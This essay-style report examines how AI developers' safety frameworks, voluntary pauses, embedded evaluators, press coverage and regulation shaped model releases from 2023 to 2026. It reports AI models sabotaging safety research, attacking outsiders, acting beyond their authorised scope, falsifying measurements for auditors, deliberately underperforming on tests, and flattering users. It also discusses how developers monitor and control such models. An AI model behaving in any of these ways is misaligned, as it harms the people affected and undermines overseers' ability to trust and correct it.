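Other developers' frameworks have treated misalignment differently. xAI's August 2025 framework had a real misalignment threshold, a numerical limit on dishonesty. But the limit was 50% on a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had exploratory levels for a model's ability to undermine human control, while Meta's first framework, also from 2025, covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons.

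### How binding the promises have been

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the closest thing the industry has to an agreement on stopping a release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and no outside body can rule that a company has crossed one. The companies also report on their own compliance, as Anthropic does on a page about its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

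Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

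Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it would delay until it was at least as careful as they were.

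These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most dangerous case, and by Anthropic's own description the present situation is close to it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wrote in November that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. The promise to delay also weakens as Anthropic's lead shrinks, and it lapses once the company no longer believes that lead is significant, even if the model is still unsafe. Any further delay would be voluntary.

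In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks the new policy will have some influence on the company but is designed around flexibility. The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. This is probably sincere, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something.

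In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the option of adjusting its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk didn't increase, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. These conditions make the clause stricter than a general right to match competitors, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether overall risk had increased.

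These clauses are hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which had no exception for cases where a rival is careless. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may consider rivals when setting them, but nobody has the authority to judge whether that reply is good enough.

Companies also disagree with outsiders about what their rules mean. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High hacking ability, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also operate independently over long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in a column explaining the risk. The next column, which lists OpenAI's obligations, includes the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment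 and doesn't mention autonomy. The experts' reading seems more natural, though OpenAI's is possible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to make the same defence for them.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

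A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. This is a serious limitation in areas like security, where companies have good reasons to keep details private. But either way, a promise that outsiders can't check does little to restrain a company.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear point at which a company would pause development. The grades predate the 2026 rewrites. They also assess only what companies wrote, so they are little evidence of whether anyone followed the rules.

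Companies sometimes assess their own compliance with their safety policies. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page its lapses in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it left some basic techniques out of others, which could have made the model look less capable than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between them from three months to six. There was an argument for this, since rushed tests may be worse, but it also shows how easily a company can fix a breach by changing the rule.

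### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, and its change log lists no removal of one since April, so the policy did not require this decision. Early in April, Anthropic had amended the policy to clarify that it could pause development or deployment even when not required to.

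The general public waited about two months for a comparable model, Claude Fable 5. The Next Web reports that it topped every major benchmark when it was released in June, so Anthropic may have given up significant sales in the meantime.

Outside scrutiny explains less here than in the later cases, because the June executive order and the summer's break-ins had not happened yet. Anthropic profits from a reputation for caution, and withholding a model as too powerful is also good advertising. But a company that cared only about revenue would probably have looked for a way to sell the model sooner.

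The decision was about misuse, and choosing customers carefully would not have stopped the sabotage of safety research that AISI saw in its tests of the model that month.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a written threshold affecting a release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Its framework called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

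The halt that followed was only partial. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that some training and evaluation of Astra met its new security requirements and that many other workloads were still paused. The company now monitored every use of Astra with tools. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the activity.

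OpenAI wrote these measures, decided they were adequate and announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. It could argue that they were the specified safeguards, so work could continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite of the company's main security document. The revision may improve the rules, but it also means that a company reached its highest threshold for the first time and then began to change the document that sets it.

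OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the possible Critical rating. It kept filters against hacking on the public version and restricted the full hacking capabilities to a small group. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and it reported great cost and delays to its research.

The Hugging Face attack had happened a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI gave both the attack and the Critical rating as reasons for the new safeguards. The threshold probably explains why OpenAI restricted hacking, since the attack alone didn't require it to classify Astra. The attack better explains why OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring during training, which it began doing immediately afterwards. Neither the attack nor the rating led OpenAI to treat misalignment as a bar to release. The system card available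 on the day Astra came out included AISI's finding that the model had attacked outsiders without being asked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer withholding a model because it was misaligned. OpenAI planned to release it publicly in October but shelved it after internal tests found problems with deception and unauthorised action. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

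The three tracked categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require this. In its legal-compliance framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk. That promise might have applied here, but the company had no fixed limit for such behaviour. More plausibly, staff reported a bad result and executives acted on it.

They did so under unusual pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, regulators were asking questions, and in September the company had paused training after further incidents. On the day the decision became public, the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, though it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. A release that went badly in October would have been far more damaging than one in April. The effect of this pressure can't be separated from that of the researchers'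 concerns, and the two probably reinforced each other.

GPT-6.2 Astra went on general release in mid-November, about seven weeks after the decision, so OpenAI lost a launch and some weeks of sales. Because it kept selling the original Astra throughout, the decision cost it less than withholding a model would cost a company with nothing else to sell.

OpenAI released Astra in September but withheld its successor, GPT-6.1, a few weeks later. One possible explanation is that OpenAI compares each model with the last one. It justified releasing Astra by saying it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-6.1 was less aligned than Astra, the same rule would have blocked its release. Such a rule would prevent a company's models from becoming steadily less aligned, but a model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still be dangerous, especially if it is also more capable.

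### Anthropic's hold of 30 November

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and announced a six-week postponement of training its next model. News reports often confused the two, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them.

Anthropic paused the release because of concerns about misuse. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. That delay is more relevant to misalignment because it restricted what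 the model could do inside the company.

Anthropic's written policy requires the company's filters to be at least as strong as its original ones. Amodei applied a higher standard, suited to the model's capability, which the policy does not define. As with Mythos Preview, the company did more than its rules required. Because that was voluntary, it could do less next time, or end the pause whenever it decides that the filters are good enough.

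Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure for lost sales. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Investors didn't seem to punish the company immediately for holding back a product. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else.

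Anthropic faced plenty of outside pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of its debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Over the weekend before the announcement, rumours also spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which the company hasn't confirmed and some experts dismissed. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Criticism probably affected how much he announced and when, but a company that only wanted to placate its critics could have made a smaller concession than stopping its own launches.

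### Embedded evaluators

In all four decisions, outsiders had to rely largely on the company's account of why it acted. Embedded evaluators, who have near-employee access, are meant to solve this problem. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators in September, and OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, an evaluation organisation, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was redacted, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

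Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, started on that tier. Anthropic has also begun working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business. According to the same news report, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

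Companies have reason to protect those secrets, since an evaluator may also work for a rival. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team is walled off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. But an evaluator may need information about how a model was trained to judge whether it is misaligned. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept in practice, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide.

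Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. More importantly, bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can issue orders, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can publish what they find but can't stop a release.

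Outside evaluators could still matter a great deal. An evaluator who sees a bad test result before launch can tell the public why a company went ahead anyway. In the earlier cases, nobody without such access could do this. Executives who expect such disclosure may decide differently. METR would have to publish quickly to affect a release, and it has asked developers to accept timely publication and private interviews with staff.

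### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and no court or agency can enforce it. If a company publicly claimed to comply and didn't, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to accuse it of deceiving customers, depending on what the company had told them.

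The Accord brought in companies that have shown less interest in safety rules than Anthropic. It also gave the administration something to cite when a signatory behaves badly. But the Accord didn't create a common threshold for misalignment that auditors could check companies against, so a company with excellent internal controls could still decide to release a model that deceives people.

Little progress can clearly be attributed to the Accord so far. The clearest example on its subject is METR's presence at Anthropic, which began about two weeks after the Accord, but Amodei had already promised that on 12 September. He now wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which suggests he doesn't expect the Accord to be enough.

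### Imitation and rivalry

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy of spreading good practice through competition a "Race to the Top", and some evidence beyond his own recollection supports it. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Anthropic with the idea of publishing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and credits Meta for some of its criteria for choosing risks. OpenAI also matched the promise on embedded evaluators within days. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and most large developers now have one.

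Weak practices can spread in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to careless rivals, and ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on rivals' behavior. Anthropic may have been responding to the same competition rather than copying OpenAI. But that competition worries the critics, because if each developer relaxes its rules when another does, a single careless company can loosen the rules for all of them.

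Which effect is stronger probably depends on the practice. Publishing a report or admitting six evaluators costs little and makes a company look good to recruits. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up. Imitation is therefore likely to work best for disclosure and worst for decisions to withhold a model. Stelling and colleagues' scores support this to some extent. They estimated that a company adopting the best existing practice from every framework would score only 52%, so even perfect imitation would leave much undone.

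Amodei concedes that the strategy works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore racing towards both safety and superintelligence, and that its idea of the "top" is still woefully inadequate. Amodei answers that he would stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise this in time, and no written threshold specifies when it should stop.

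The two arguments differ most on what happens when stopping is expensive. None of the four decisions tested this properly, because OpenAI and Anthropic could each keep selling an earlier model while they waited, and each delay or restriction so far has been short enough for the company to recover. A harder test would be whether a developer that had fallen behind would withhold its only competitive model if that model were misaligned.

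## Pressure from the press, the public and employees

OpenAI's own researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but journalists and regulators were already asking about the company's agents when executives shelved the model. Publicity can influence a launch decision by leading customers to leave, officials to intervene, employees to protest or resign, or investors to sell their shares. Losing customers is market pressure, so only the other three responses can show whether publicity has an effect beyond lost sales. One newspaper story often provokes several of these responses at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

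### Bing's hostile chatbot

In early February 2023, Microsoft previewed a new Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. On 16 February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and claimed he wasn't happily married. Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards, though he admitted in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot* that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone.

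Microsoft reacted the next day by capping conversations at five questions per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge*, its notice to users, explained that long sessions could confuse the model. Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* linked the timing to several days of press reports. The cap was a minor concession, since by Microsoft's own count only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six questions per session and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. By May, Microsoft (2023) was opening the chatbot to more people.

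Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had already complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and told him that nobody would listen if he reported it. Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, couldn't verify the replies, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing Sydney, a precursor of the new Bing, in India.

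Microsoft capped conversations with the chatbot 86 days after Gupta's complaint and one day after Roose's column. Gupta was using an earlier version, and his forum post may never have reached anyone who could act on it. Still, the two men described much the same behaviour, and the main difference was that Roose wrote for a national newspaper. No regulator ordered the change, so Microsoft may have been protecting its new product's reputation with customers.

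### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

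OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

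The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It sided with the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI says it could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users were also posting absurd examples of the flattery online that weekend. OpenAI credits both its own monitoring and user feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the public mockery sped up the reversal.

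The most useful result of the update may be a rule about future launches. OpenAI had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a launch. After the update, it promised to treat deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to stop one, even without precise measurements and even if users liked the model. The fault that prompted this promise was obvious, but the promise also covers faults that users might never notice. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits that promise, though OpenAI may have made it for other reasons. OpenAI also still decides how much deception is enough to stop a launch.

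### Users demand GPT-4o back

Public pressure also led OpenAI to restore a model it had withdrawn. The company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users complained that this had disrupted their work routines, and others that they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through depression. On 10 August, Altman announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that customers had been cancelling their subscriptions.

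Users were asking for the more sycophantic model, by OpenAI's own measure. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its GPT-5 replacement scored 0.052, where lower is better, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI did not bring back the notorious April update. That same weekend, according to Platformer, the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of 96,000 public ChatGPT conversations. Its reporters found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them.

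GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. OpenAI retired it on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026), but TechRadar's *Time to cancel* reported fresh anger.

The people who wanted GPT-4o back mostly used market pressure, and they got it back in three days. Many had a fair complaint, since OpenAI had given them no warning. Platformer argued that AI companies should give people several months to move to a new model unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That norm would make it harder for a company to quickly withdraw a popular model after discovering a moderate fault in it. The people a flattering chatbot harms most may also be the least likely to complain, because they believe what it tells them.

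### Grok's sexualised images

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, is the clearest case of publicity putting pressure on a developer through officials. In late December 2025, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported.

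Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The prime minister's office complained that this only turned illegal images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reported that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

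Two days later, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also stopped Grok from generating new images of that kind in some jurisdictions (Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation.

X restricted the feature nine days after the regulator's first contact, and about three weeks after the images began to spread widely. X had a strong reason to act, because governments could block access across a whole country and two had already done so.

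The Grok case was largely one of misuse, since people asked for the images. Officials also had unusual advantages, because anyone could see the harm and sharing such images was already illegal in Britain. Even so, Ofcom had to explain on 3 February that the Online Safety Act only partly covers AI chatbots. If a model quietly falsified its users' data, the evidence would be harder to find, and the problem would probably fall outside the remit of a regulator of online content. Grok also remained on general release in most countries while X fixed one of its features.

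### Employees who warn or leave

Employees often know about a fault before anyone outside the company, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories asked the companies to accept open criticism, drop agreements that restrict it, set up an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and promise not to retaliate (Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies for more*).

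California's SB 53 later turned part of this into law. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. But it covers only staff whose job involves managing critical safety risks, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying test result before a launch would have much less protection.

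Resignations attract attention, but they also remove a cautious person from the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. His move supports Amodei's theory that companies compete for staff on safety, but OpenAI kept releasing models.

Employees can make a company reverse a decision when nearly all of them agree. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave over the dismissal, and he was back within days. Employees have never publicly used that much power to stop a model. Many hold shares in their company, which gives them a financial reason to want its launches to succeed.

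### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest employee campaign so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. They came from nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao.

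*Pacing the Frontier* warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Its one request was that the US government back an international project to build the technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI development advances. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on thezvi, that the signatories were asking for mechanisms to be ready in future, not for a slower pace now. He thinks people with quite different views of the danger were able to sign because of this distinction.

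The companies responded warmly, on the whole:

- OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools.
- Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" across the field.
- Google told Bloomberg that it was committed to developing AI safely, without addressing the request.
- Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

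This is a strange kind of pressure, since the chief executive of one of the companies signed the letter and two of the companies endorsed it. The signatories addressed the US government and asked nothing of their employers. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That could matter to a company that would hold back if it trusted others to do the same. But Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government, which the letter did not commit anyone to do.

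A signatory could agree with the whole text and still help launch a misaligned model the following week. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest to addressing individual releases in his personal comment. He worried that new models every couple of weeks would raise the consequences of misalignment faster than people could reduce the risk. Whether someone like him can object inside the company and be heard probably matters more to any particular launch. OpenAI's researchers objected and were heard with GPT-6.1 Astra. Such objections usually stay private, so it is impossible to count how often executives overrule them.

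### Investors

Investors have reacted strongly to an AI error at least once. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed Google's Bard chatbot getting a fact wrong. But investors may have been more worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just announced the new Bing. That worry would push a company to release models faster. According to Mollman, the AI researcher Gary Marcus suggested later that month that Microsoft's launch had forced Google to abandon its caution.

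Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may give investors more influence. A listed American company must tell shareholders about material risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. A known and serious misalignment problem in a flagship product might count as material. But these rules mainly encourage disclosure, and shareholders who learn of a problem may still prefer the revenue.

### Polls and the November 2026 elections

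Officials are more likely to act if voters want them to, and Americans were wary of AI well before the break-ins of 2026. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half said more concerned and 10% said more excited. That spring, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development.

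These answers show what people prefer, but not how strongly. Neither question mentioned a model that misbehaves, or the possibility of having to wait for a product they wanted. Many ChatGPT users who chose safety rules in a survey might still have joined the campaign to bring back GPT-4o.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a better test of how much people care. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The same two issues led CBS News' exit polls (CBS News, 2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) attributes the result mainly to inflation, corruption and Trump himself. Shortly before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*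 (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised other polls as showing broad distrust of AI but little sign that it decided people's votes.

Some politicians see the result differently. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that winning candidates in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his successful campaign for Congress. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so it is hard to say whether these themes gained them any votes.

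Voters in many places also approved local restrictions on data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes such restrictions, but is right that the measures don't amount to a national verdict. The votes weren't about how models behave, and people voting on a data centre may be thinking of their electricity bills.

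Two rival AI industry networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, also put $50.7 million into the primaries. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman helps to fund, opposes strict regulation, while Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, favours it. Both largely withdrew before the general election, which HR NEWS links to the public's dislike of data centres and AI. But the money had some effect earlier in the year, when Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a House primary after the industry spent heavily against him.

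The elections may affect AI policy even if AI didn't decide them, because Democrats will now control the congressional committees. Miller and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests". Like the FTC's subpoenas, these could reveal internal test results, but the documents usually take months to arrive, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

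### Research on news coverage and policy

News coverage can change what governments do even when the underlying facts are the same. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster during the busiest news periods needed about six times as many deaths as one during the quietest to have the same chance of American aid. A disaster during the Olympic Games needed about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

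The study is persuasive because the timing of the Olympics has nothing to do with the severity of an earthquake. But officials already have the power and money to send aid, and hardly anyone opposes it. Blocking a profitable model would be a much harder decision. If the result carries over at all, it suggests that a bad finding published during a busy news week will get less of a response than the same finding in a quiet one.

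The evidence on public opinion is more discouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) compared opinion surveys with federal action on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once they accounted for those of affluent Americans and organised interest groups. When one in five affluent Americans supported a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time, compared with 45% when four in five did.

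Critics reply that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion counted. The study also covers ordinary legislation, which moves slowly, and officials might respond more to public opinion after a sudden disaster. Still, an 80% majority for safety rules is weaker evidence that Congress will act than it first appears. Amodei and the many senior researchers who support some form of federal control may influence Congress more than public opinion does, and so may the money other executives spend to oppose it.

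### Faults that only tests reveal

The public learned of Bing's hostility, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's images after people had begun using the products. Ordinary users could recognise each fault and share a screenshot of it, so nobody needed to argue about whether it was real, and the companies could act quickly.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Apollo Research tested it for deception. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model would submit falsified measurements to auditors, break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately underperform in tests to avoid losing capabilities. These are classic signs of misalignment, but users could not easily see them. The uproar in the week of the launch was about the loss of GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI responded to that. GPT-5 did deceive less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, so withdrawing it in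 favour of o3 would have made little sense.

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger test. OpenAI disclosed AISI's alarming findings in the model's system card on release day, but kept selling the model even after AISI published its full results. So making the evidence public did not stop sales, at least when it came out on the same day as the product and involved simulated victims.

Publicity may also discourage companies from looking for hidden faults or reporting them, because a developer that publishes an embarrassing result invites bad press it could have avoided by not running the test. If newspapers treat every admission as a scandal, companies will disclose less. Laws that require testing and disclosure would reduce this problem, and so would embedded evaluators who can publish what they find.

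A real incident makes misalignment much easier to explain. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents turned an obscure laboratory fault into something that reporters could describe and legislators could ask about. More than 1,000 AI company employees signed a public letter about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI added a test based on the attack and, a few months later, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for related behaviour. Publicity about one model seems to have affected how the company judged a later one, as also seems to have happened with the flattering GPT-4o.

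Publicity could stop the release of the first model with a hidden fault only if someone revealed the test results before the launch. An employee could leak them or an outside evaluator could publish them, and either would have to explain the danger in terms that officials or executives took seriously. None of the well-known cases from 2023 to 2026 happened this way.

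## Whether awareness arrives in time

A leaked test result helps only if someone acts on it before the danger has spread. The response lag, from the first evidence to an enforced restriction, has four parts:

1. Detection: someone recognises the evidence as a sign of danger.
2. Awareness: officials or the public learn of it.
3. Decision: a person or body with the power to restrict the model chooses to do so.
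4. Enforcement: the restriction takes effect, or officials can start using a new law.

### Where the time goes

| Response | First evidence | Awareness | Decision | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter on Claude Fable 5 | 9–12 June 2026 | By 12 June | 12 June | Same night | 3 days at most |
| California's disclosure law | No single date | First bill (SB 1047), February 2024 | Signature of SB 53, September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months from the first bill |
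| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No single date | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Political agreement, December 2023 | August 2026 | 63 months from the proposal |
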